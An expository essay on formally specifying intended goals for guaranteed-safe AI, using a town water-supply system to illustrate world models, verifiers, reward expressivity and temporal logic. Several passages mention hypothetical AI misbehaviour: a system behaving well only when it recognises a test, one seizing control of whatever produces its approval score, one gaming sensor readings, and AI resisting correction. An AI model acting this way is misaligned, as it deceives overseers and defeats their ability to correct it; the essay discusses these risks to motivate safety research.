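# Formally specifying intended goals as the basis for a guarantee of AI alignment

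## What a goal specification is and what a guarantee needs from it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them want. Most work on it is training and testing, in which developers reward good behaviour, search for bad behaviour and correct what they find. A smaller line of research borrows from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that a program or circuit has a certain property. Researchers in this area hope that developers could one day have a proof that a powerful system is aligned, or at least a firm numerical bound on the risk, before they switch it on.

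A proof needs a precisely stated property. An engineer can prove, given assumptions about the steel and the wind, that a bridge will carry forty tonnes, but she cannot prove that it is good. Most of the goals people propose for advanced AI seem closer to "good". Two of the most common are that a system should do what its overseers intend and that it should benefit humanity, and it is far from obvious that either can be turned into a statement that could be proved.

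The intended goal is what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not they have written it down. A specification is a precise statement of the property that someone checks the system against. The specification gap is the difference between the two.

Suppose a town's water board puts an AI system in charge of the water supply. The system reads sensors in the reservoir, the treatment works and the mains, and it opens valves, sets pumps and doses the water with chlorine. The board members would say roughly that they want everyone in the town to have enough safe water, now and in dry years to come, at a fair price and without ruining the river, and that they want the system to follow their instructions in the spirit in which they give them. This is an intended goal in ordinary words. It contains small versions of both grand goals, since the board members are the overseers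 and the townspeople stand in for humanity. A verifier can't use this goal until somebody defines "enough", "safe", "fair" and "in the spirit".

### Why some writers want assurance before deployment

For most software, it is good enough to test it and then fix what fails. Some writers think this won't work for a sufficiently capable AI system, because its first serious failure might be impossible to correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment then has to hold once it is. Every safe test takes place before that point, on a system that either can't do these things or is weak enough for developers to fool it into thinking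 it can. Any inference from those tests to the later system therefore relies on a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody has tested that theory on a system with that much power. They compare this to testing a potential dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of his town, which is a poor trial because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out.

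*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary safety engineering. Testing can reveal failures, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its makers can infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but the inference no longer holds if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Worse, a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being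 tested.

A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. These are fair questions, but the case for assurance in advance holds even with considerable doubt about all three, because it requires only that some failures are irreversible. A water board already knows about such failures, since a town that has drunk contaminated water for a week cannot undo it.

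Assurance does not have to mean proof, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, also on the book's website, that they are not calling for provably safe AI. They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about behaviour in the real world can fail if we are wrong about how the real world works. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. Someone could prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But if an attacker switches the two neighbouring cells on and off very fast, the electrical disturbance flips the cell between them. The proof fails because it assumed idealised transistors. They add that society is right to take some justified risks, and that they object to an extreme danger, not a small remaining one that a proof might remove.

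### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and his sixteen co-authors want something close to what Yudkowsky and Soares think is unattainable. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded research programme, pursues a version of the same idea.

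Formally, a system's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. For every history of observations and actions, π gives the probabilities of the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the guarantee holds if the result falls within a range that people have declared permissible.

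For the water board, ψ(π, m) might be the probability, according to the model, that the chlorine level at every tap stays between two limits for the next year, and the permissible range might be 0.9999 and above. The model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one because some things, such as when people will run their baths, are hard to predict. The modeller can list possible patterns of demand without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier then has to show that the property holds for all of them.

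This set-up limits what a goal can look like. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can handle only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, such as "never order a dose above this limit". The board cares about outcomes, and a specification can mention them only if the model contains them. If the model covers flows and pressures but no people, no formula over it can be about illness. The framework also uses a scale from 0 to 1 and excludes open-ended scores of the state of the world, so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and have no reason to push further. "Benefit humanity as much as possible" therefore does not fit as it stands, but "benefit humanity at least this much" might. The framework can still cover more than avoiding accidents. Its proponents use "safety" broadly, for whichever requirements of correct behaviour matter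 most, and would ideally have society settle those requirements by collective deliberation.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A verifier's proofs apply only to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the probability that a proven property also holds in the real world. Suppose a verifier has proven a property for the first n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The model is then right about all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it is right throughout, the real world has done what the model allowed for, so the property holds there too. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

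If the model is right 999 times in a thousand and the water system adjusts its valves once an hour, then after a thousand steps, or about six weeks, the proof guarantees only a 37 per cent chance that the water has stayed within its limits. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that bound falls to roughly 0.00016. To promise the town 99 per cent for the year, the board would need an ε of about one in 870,000.

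This is a lower bound, and the true chance may be much higher, since a model can be wrong about a leak in a side street without anyone's water becoming unsafe. But the multiplication is valid only if ε caps the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. If we know only that each step's overall error probability is at most ε, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run, and the safe bound drops to 1 − nε, which is zero for the same numbers. The board also can't infer ε from the model's record of good predictions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can lead to unsafe decisions.

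Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ways to manage this. Operators can authorise a system for a short period and verify it again before renewing the authorisation, which keeps n small. They can also watch for signs that the world model is failing and switch to a trustworthy backup if they see any. Simply turning the system off would not always be enough, because if it runs a town's water supply, for example, the town still needs water while engineers investigate.

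The more basic objection is that the world may be too complicated for any adequate model. Rowhammer looks like a case in point: an ε that nobody had thought to put a number on. Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers. A model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can take that into account. An AI system that could carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible if the danger is real. And every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that might be false; a world model at least puts them where people can inspect them. The last answer seems to me the strongest of the three on its face, but

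 it is a defence of writing assumptions down, and it leaves open whether anyone can write down good enough ones. The second is shakier. The accurate picture might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can read, whereas the framework needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate.

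The bound does not account for errors in the specification, so if the board has written down the wrong property, reducing ε to zero only makes it more certain that the board will get the wrong thing.

### From no specification to a complete one

Dalrymple and colleagues rate ways of producing a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the water supply. A "black box" is a system whose inner workings people cannot interpret.

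| Level | What serves as the specification | The water supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The board switches the system on and hopes |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | Engineers and residents rate what the system does |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A second AI reads the board's charter and rules on each plan |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited, fairly tractable properties | "Mains pressure never falls below the minimum" |
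| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | "The water is always safe to drink", with a trained network judging "safe to drink" |
| 5 | A formula built from parts that AI has written and people have audited | The same sentence, with definitions of "safe to drink" that chemists and doctors have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive safety properties, at great effort | A definition of harm to anyone in the town, by any route |
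| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | All that the townspeople care about, including what they would give up for cheaper water |

The scale combines how much a specification covers, which increases from level 3 to 6 to 7, with how much of its meaning people can read for themselves, which increases from level 2 to 4 to 5. A board could reasonably prefer a narrow rule it understands to a broad one it has to take on trust, even though the broad one ranks higher.

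Designers of robots, drones and medical devices already write level 3 specifications routinely, for example that a robot will avoid collisions with a stated probability, or that a controller will keep a machine inside a safe region. Open-ended tasks are harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the formula needs a very detailed world model. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers often fall back on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want, but a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal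 once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

"Benefit humanity", taken literally, belongs at level 7. "Do what the overseers intend" is harder to place because it is only one short sentence, but it would cover nearly as much as a level 7 specification if someone could define "intend" in terms that a world model contains.

### The right system, and the system built right

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the earlier edition of the 2026 agenda, expresses the distinction through two questions that systems engineers use. Verification addresses "did I build the system right?" by checking that the system meets its specification. Validation addresses "did I build the right system?", which includes checking that the specification captures the intended goal. The 2026 edition makes the same distinction.

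A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people intended. *claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing formal statements with the plain-language requirements behind them, explains that a verifier checks a system only against the specification. Suppose a town's water board specifies that chlorine at the outlet of the treatment works always stays between two limits, and a verifier proves it. The proof may be flawless, but if old pipes on the east side of town leach lead into the water, people there will still be drinking lead.

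The same gap appears in simpler tasks. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking a programmer to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, under one reading the program keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Under another, it removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A programmer can turn either reading into a formal specification and prove a program correct against it. Which reading is right depends on what the user meant, and Lahiri stresses that the user is the only authority on that. The board's "fair price" is probably even harder to specify correctly than "remove duplicates".

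People also often confuse the problem of writing a goal down with the problem of getting a trained system to adopt it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of specification that help separate the two. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, such as moving a mug across a room in good time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that penalises slowness and rewards keeping a distance from other objects. The revealed specification is what the system does once it is running. A mistake in writing the goal down makes the design specification differ from the ideal one, while a failure to adopt the goal makes the system's behaviour differ from the design specification.

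One of their cases shows the first kind on its own. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. The tool learned to mark down phrases like "women's chess club captain". It accurately predicted whom Amazon used to hire, so a verifier that checked it against that standard could have passed it. The mistake was using past hires as the measure of a good candidate.

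A system can fail to adopt a goal even when the goal is well specified. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a system trained on human approval might find that the surest way to get a high score is to take control of whatever produces it. The water system might likewise learn to keep the sensor readings in the healthy range instead of keeping the water healthy, as the board wanted.

The guaranteed safe approach addresses this problem in a way that ordinary training does not. The verifier checks the policy or its outputs directly, and nothing reaches the valves without passing the check. If the proof is sound and the world model is accurate, it does not matter how developers produced the system or what the network learned in training. However, the specification has to be more accurate than a training objective. A network trained on a slightly wrong objective may, with luck, learn the sensible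 thing anyway, but a verifier with a slightly wrong specification will approve whatever satisfies it, including plans that would have horrified the board. Even if a system perfectly adopts whatever goal its designers write, it remains an open question whether they can write out the intended goal accurately enough for the guarantee.

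## Goals written as utility functions and rewards

Economists and computer scientists have a standard way to write a goal as mathematics, called a utility function. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the preferred option is the one with the higher expected number. A utility function that covered everything the townspeople want would give the water board the complete encoding at the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

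### The expected-utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when somebody's preferences have this form. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery yields various outcomes with known probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate its four axioms, which for the water board come to this:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the board prefers one or is indifferent between them.
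- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

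A set of preferences satisfies all four if and only if some utility function u represents it, meaning that the board prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, as with temperature scales.

Continuity also gives a way to assign the numbers. Suppose a full supply has the value 1 and a contaminated supply has the value 0. To value a summer hosepipe ban, we ask the board for the highest risk of contamination it would accept to avoid the ban. If that risk is one in a thousand, the ban is worth 0.999.

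The board still has to answer that question itself, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable number exists if the board's preferences are orderly enough. The board has to judge every outcome, and if an outcome consists of thirty yes-or-no facts about the town, there are about a billion outcomes. Designers can reduce the work by assuming that the facts contribute separately to an outcome's value, but that assumption about what the board wants may be false.

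Anyone checking a utility function has to examine the choices it implies, because its numbers can't be checked one at a time. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 means nothing apart from the preferences it helps to represent, since two functions can give the same outcome very different numbers and still agree on every choice.

Psychologists have shown that people also violate the axioms often. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals can be rational even when their behaviour is not. That may be right, but the board must still decide which of its conflicting judgements express the goal and which are mistakes.

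### Why some utility function always fits

The claim that a system "maximises a utility function" means almost nothing if outcomes can be described in as much detail as one likes, so it does not show that the system has sensible aims. For example, a water system that floods the high street every Tuesday is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if the utility function assigns 1 to every complete history in which it does so and 0 to every other history.

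Preferences that look incoherent can also become coherent when outcomes are described in more detail. If the board chooses the reservoir over the river, the river over the borehole, and the borehole over the reservoir, it violates transitivity. But if "the reservoir when the river was the alternative" and "the reservoir when the borehole was the alternative" count as different outcomes, there is no cycle. The axioms constrain the board only after someone has decided which differences between outcomes count, and that decision is already part of specifying what the board wants.

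A similar result holds for the step-by-step rewards that AI developers use. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is the best policy under some reward function, such as one that gives 1 point for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. The existence of such a function is therefore no evidence that a policy is aligned, and a designer must already know the right policy to construct a reward function this way.

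### From whole histories to single steps

For a system that runs for years, an outcome is a whole history of readings and valve settings. Nobody can write down a number for each history, so designers write a reward function instead, which gives a number to each single step. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. With states s and actions a, the total score is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

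where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to get a high expected total. Its founding assumption is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004: everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

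Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when this is true. If the reward may depend on the entire past, the four axioms are enough. Given a utility function u over histories, we can define the reward for each step as the change in u that the step causes, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

A reward based on changes needs to penalise declines as well as reward improvements. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time but doesn't penalise herself for slower days. She earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. Similarly, a water system rewarded for every improvement in water quality could dirty the water in order to clean it.

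Such a reward needs a complete memory of the past. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step, and let A and B be two ways in which things might go on afterwards. The axiom requires that placing t in front of both multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B. In terms of utility,

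u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Rearranging gives u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t, then B) − γ(t)u(B). Since this holds for every A and B, each side depends only on t. Writing that quantity as r(t) gives u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is a reward for the step plus the discounted value of the rest. The converse also holds, so preferences over histories can be represented by a Markov reward of this kind if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

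The fifth axiom is much more restrictive than it looks. It allows a past step to weaken the board's preference between two futures, but never to reverse it. Suppose that in a drought the system has to cut off water to either the east side or the west side each day, and the board wants them to take turns. This ordinary wish for fairness violates the axiom, because which side the board wants cut off today depends on which side was cut off yesterday.

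### The disinfectant proof

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind, and proves that for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. The first kind is a set of acceptable policies, where a reward must score every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the top score. The second is an ordering of policies, which may be partial, so the designer can call some policies excellent and others terrible and leave the rest unranked. The third is an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions.

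A small example shows the core of the proof. Suppose the board will accept disinfectant A day and night, or disinfectant B day and night, but not one by day and the other at night, because their residues react in the pipes. The state is just the time of day. The rewards for using A and B are dA and dB by day, and nA and nB at night.

1. The two accepted policies score dA + nA and dB + nB, and the two mixtures score dA + nB and dB + nA, so each pair adds up to dA + dB + nA + nB.
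2. If both accepted policies scored higher than both mixtures, the first pair would have the larger sum, which is a contradiction.

Discounting makes no difference, because it only rescales the day terms and the night terms. The same argument applies to the other two kinds of task, since "A all day or B all day, and nothing else" can also be written as an ordering of policies or of one-day trajectories.

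If the board picks A and rewards its use without considering B, the reward works only while A is available both day and night. Any reward that makes A day and night the single best policy must have dA greater than dB, because otherwise switching to B by day would not lower the total reward. Suppose a delivery fails and there is no A left for the night. The system can use B day and night, which the board accepts, or A by day and B at night, which it forbids. The first option scores dB + nB and the second scores dA + nB, so the system chooses the forbidden mix.

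Failures of this kind are common in the small environments that Abel and colleagues tested, most of which had four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked how many of these sets a reward could express. The share was below 100 per cent in nearly every setting and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though they warn that such trends may not hold elsewhere. They also found an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment and returns a suitable reward or reports that there is none. However, the designer has to give it a list of the acceptable policies or an ordering, and the board has neither.

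### Several objectives, risk and what remains possible

Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one first, because training seldom finds the best policy and the system will end up with one ranked lower. Maier, Maier and David (2025) support this premise about training in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, where they argue that limits on models, data and computing power each leave a gap between a trained system's score and the best possible score, however well the objective is written.

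By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. The board might want to put health first and consider cost only to break ties. It might want to judge a plan by its worst-served district, or to minimise cost once health has reached a certain level. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces any of these orderings, except in degenerate cases such as when the objectives never conflict. (Their theorem is a relative of an older one about adding up different people's utilities.)

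This matters less in practice, because for any finite list of plans, a large enough weight on health will reproduce "health first" exactly. But the designers have to know the list when they choose the weight, and people want capable systems to find plans they didn't expect. If the system later finds a plan that is very slightly worse for health and enormously cheaper, the sum may favour it.

Attitudes to risk are harder to express as rewards. Offered either 5 points for certain or an even chance of 11 points or nothing, a maximiser of expected reward takes the gamble, because it is worth 5.5 points on average. A cautious board could instead use a utility function over whole histories, such as the square root of the total, which makes the certain option worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same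 order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The square root ranks trajectories in the same order as the total but isn't a rescaled and shifted version of it, so the board can't turn its utility function into a Markov reward.

Some risk limits can't be expressed even as a utility function over histories. Suppose the board wants the cheapest plan whose chance of contaminating the supply is at most 10 in 10,000. Plan 1 has a chance of 8 in 10,000. Plan 2 is cheaper but has a chance of 15 in 10,000, so the board prefers plan 1. If a coin flip then decides between the chosen plan and a third plan that carries no risk, the chances fall to 4 and 7.5 in 10,000. Both are within the limit, so the board now prefers the gamble that includes plan 2, because it is cheaper. This reversal violates the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with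 a similar example. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about living things, which have to gather food while keeping their risk within a limit they can survive.

A verifier avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't have to maximise anything. It can check that the chance of contamination is below the limit and leave the question of cost to somebody else. It can also check several scores against several thresholds. Miura proves, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random. For the disinfectants, let a score be +1 for using A by day and −1 for using A at night, and require a total of exactly zero (an upper and a lower threshold). Both accepted policies pass and both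 mixtures fail. But a policy that tosses a fresh coin each morning and each evening also has an expected total of zero, so it passes the check even though it mixes the disinfectants half the time.

The last class of goals that Skalse and Abate examine concerns what remains possible. For example, the board might insist that its engineers must always be able to take back manual control. The engineers may never do so, so a record of what happened can't be used to tell whether the system complied. In any one known environment, a designer can work out which states would still let the engineers take over and penalise all the others. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does this across all environments, unless the goal never depended on what was possible. They consider it unsatisfactory to write a separate reward for each environment, since the point of reinforcement learning is to act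 in environments that nobody has modelled. This objection is weaker for a guarantee, because the verifier needs a world model anyway. But the reward is then only as good as that model, and somebody has to recompute it whenever the model changes. Some temporal logics can state such goals directly.

### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to the disinfectant proof is that the state left out necessary information. If the state includes which disinfectant the system used by day, the reward can be 1 at night for using the same one again and 0 otherwise. Both accepted policies then score 1 and both mixtures score 0. Bowling and colleagues agree that a richer state resolves such cases and can also allow rewards to express some kinds of caution about risk. But it doesn't help express the limit on the chance of contamination, which even utilities over complete histories could not express.

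Researchers can add memory systematically with a reward machine, a small automaton that reads a sequence of labelled events, such as "A used" or "east side cut off", and outputs rewards as it moves between a finite number of internal states. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine keeps just enough memory to convert a reward that depends on history into an ordinary one, so that standard training methods work again.

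Somebody has to provide the labels that a reward machine uses. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) observes that without an appropriate labelling function, reward machines can't represent even ordinary Markov tasks, and proposes a variant that doesn't need a separate one. "A used" is easy to detect, but detecting "the water is unsafe" or "the board would object" is most of the original problem, which a machine doesn't solve if it takes such labels as given.

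Because its memory is finite, a reward machine typically can't count without bound. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes this limit and introduces a more powerful language that can. For example, an ordinary reward machine can't express "the east side must never have had more days without water than the west" if the system runs indefinitely, because the difference between the two counts may grow larger than the machine can store.

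The number of possible states grows quickly as the state records more of the past. If it records one yes-or-no fact per hour, there are about 17 million possible records after a day. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over general histories are a reasonable target for learning. Verification is also harder because there are more states to check. If the designers keep adding to the state until it contains the entire past, they can express any goal that satisfies the four axioms, but they must again fill in a number for every history. The approach saves work only if they know in advance which few facts about the past matter.

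### When the board cannot compare two outcomes

The board may not have an ordering at all, whereas in the cases so far it had one and the difficulty was writing it down. Suppose one plan saves the river's salmon but raises everybody's bills, while another keeps bills low but loses the salmon. After a long discussion, the board thinks neither plan is better, but it doesn't think they are equally good either.

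Taking a pound off the yearly bill under the low-bill plan would test whether the board is indifferent between the two plans or finds them incomparable. An indifferent board would then prefer the low-bill plan. If the board still cannot choose, it holds the plans to be incomparable, and its preferences violate completeness.

A single number must rank the salmon plan higher than the other, lower, or exactly equal, and if it ranks them equal, the pound determines the choice. Whichever ranking the designers choose, they add a judgement that the board never made, and the system will apply it whenever the same choice comes up. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability, which is the lack of a common scale for two values.

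People who choose between two incomparable options needn't think the one they took was better, and they might choose the other next year without having changed their minds. So I'm not convinced by the argument that completeness holds because the board has to adopt some plan and its choice will reveal a ranking.

A more promising idea is to keep several utility functions, some that value the salmon highly and some that don't, and to count one plan as better than another only if every function scores it higher. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI allows for this, since it permits a set of specifications as well as a single one. When the functions rank plans differently, the system can ask the board. A system that has to ask too often is not much use, so the designers may be tempted to let it make any change that does not count as worse than the present arrangement.

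That rule can leave the town with a plan that every utility function ranks below its original one. Suppose the town starts with the low-bill plan including the extra pound off. The rule lets the system switch to the salmon plan, which is not worse, and then to the low-bill plan without the pound off, which is not worse than the salmon plan. To prevent this, the rule has to compare each new plan with all the plans the system has already given up, so the system must also remember them.

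## Goals written in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language in which designers can specify which courses of events they would accept, without assigning numerical values. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced its best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 to state what a program must do, and engineers still use it to verify software, circuits and robots.

### Four operators and a water formula

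An LTL formula describes an endless sequence of moments, such as the hours in the life of the town's water supply. Its basic parts are predicates, each of which is true or false at a given moment, such as "the water is safe". Designers join predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and add four temporal operators:

- X p (next): p is true at the next moment.
- G p (always, or "globally"): p is true now and at every later moment.
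- F p (eventually, or "finally"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- p U q (until): q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

Only X and U are necessary. F p means the same as "true U p", and G p means the same as ¬F¬p, since p always holds if it never fails.

The water board wants the water to be safe at all times, and it wants anyone who asks for a supply to get one. In LTL this is

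G(safe) ∧ G(request → F supplied).

| What happens | Does it satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|
| The water is always safe. A request comes in hour 1 and a supply in hour 3, and nobody asks again. | Yes |
| The water is always safe. Requests come in hours 1, 2 and 3, and a single supply in hour 4. | Yes, because hour 4 is later than all three requests |
| The water is always safe. A request comes in hour 1 and a supply forty years later. | Yes, because F sets no deadline |
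| Every request leads to a supply, but the water is unsafe in hour 5,000. | No, and anyone can tell from hour 5,000 onwards |
| The water is always safe. A request comes in hour 1 and no supply ever follows. | No, but there is no hour at which anyone can tell |

The second and third rows are specification gaps that the designers can close. They can use a separate pair of predicates for each household and replace "F supplied" with "supplied ∨ X supplied ∨ XX supplied", which requires supply within two hours.

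Some goals that ordinary rewards can't express are easy to write in LTL. The board's rule against mixing disinfectants A and B is G(A) ∨ G(B), and the coin-tossing policy that passed the check with several rewards breaks this formula with probability 1. If each moment is a day of drought, G(east → X west) ∧ G(west → X east) requires the two sides of town to go without water on alternate days. Software can convert any LTL formula into a finite automaton with the memory it needs, so the designers don't have to work out which facts about the past matter. Because that memory is finite, LTL can't compare two counts that may grow without limit.

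LTL describes one sequence of events at a time, so it can't state that the engineers must always be able to take back manual control. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it has operators for "on every possible future" and "on at least one possible future". The requirement becomes that on every future, at every moment, there is at least one future in which the engineers take over. A probabilistic version, PCTL, uses limits on probability instead. The formula

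P≤0.001 [F≤8760 contaminated]

is true if the chance of contamination within the next 8,760 hours, or one year, is at most 10 in 10,000. This is the kind of limit that no utility function over histories could express.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties by whether a finite record can establish a violation. If a history violates a safety property, such as G(safe), the violation is certain by some finite time, whatever happens next. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can rule that out. G(request → F supplied) is a liveness property, since a household that has waited ten years for water might still get it tomorrow.

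In temporal logic, a "safety" property is one whose violation can always be detected in finite time, whether or not the property has anything to do with danger. "The water is always contaminated" is a safety property, because one clean hour would refute it.

An inspector can catch a system violating a safety property, but never a liveness property. A verifier can prove either kind from a world model, for example by showing that every request starts a chain of steps that ends in a supply. But if the board wants to hold anyone to account, it should set a deadline, because "every request leads to a supply within two hours" is a safety property. The deadline also brings the specification closer to what the board meant.

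### Why discounted rewards can't replace formulas

Developers usually train systems with rewards, so one plan is to write the goal in LTL, translate it into a reward and train on that. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a translation can guarantee that the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the formula. The designers don't know the environment's exact probabilities, so the translation has to work whatever they are. For discounted rewards, Alur and colleagues proved that no such translation exists, even for a formula as simple as "F goal" and even if the reward may depend on the entire past.

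Suppose a main has burst and the board's formula is F repaired ("eventually repaired"). A quick patch works at once with probability 0.99, but if it fails, nobody can ever repair the pipe. A slow method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working each day, and the crew can keep trying, so it eventually works with probability 1. The slow method is therefore better by the formula. Now suppose the reward is 1 point on the day of the repair, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day. The patch's expected score is about 0.98 and the slow method's is about 0.09, so a system trained on this reward will choose the patch. Raising γ to 0.99999 reverses the result, but if the slow method's daily chance is really 1 in 100,000, the patch scores higher again. Whatever γ below 1 the designers choose, the patch will score higher if the slow method's daily chance is small enough.

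In this case, most boards would choose the method with the higher reward, because the slow method takes nearly three years on average. The formula is faulty because it doesn't account for time.

The same proof applies to G(safe) with small changes, and the mismatch there is more worrying. Suppose one pipe lining has a 1 in 100 chance of contaminating the water on the first day and is harmless after that. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance every day, so it is certain to contaminate the water eventually and has about a 97 per cent chance of doing so within a century. If the system earns 1 point for every day before the first contamination and γ is 0.99, the first lining scores 99 and the second scores 99.01, so the system chooses the lining that is certain to fail.

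Averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, removes this bias towards the near future. Alur and colleagues found such a translation for simple "always" and "eventually" formulas and left the general case open. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a translation exists for every LTL formula, provided that the reward comes from a machine with finite memory. But a learner is guaranteed to reach the best policy only in the limit, and nobody can say in advance how long it will take to get close.

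### When a tiny probability reverses the best policy

Formulas without a time limit are also very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose the system can run the pumps on schedule 1 or schedule 2, and one of them is harmless while the other has a one-in-a-million chance each hour of bursting a main. Always using schedule 1 satisfies "no main ever bursts" with probability 1 if schedule 1 is the harmless one, and with probability 0 if it isn't, because a main will eventually burst. The hourly chance of a burst under each schedule differs by only one in a million between the two cases, but the best policy in one case is the worst in the other. Alur and colleagues prove, with a similar example adapted from earlier work, that this can happen however small the difference is.

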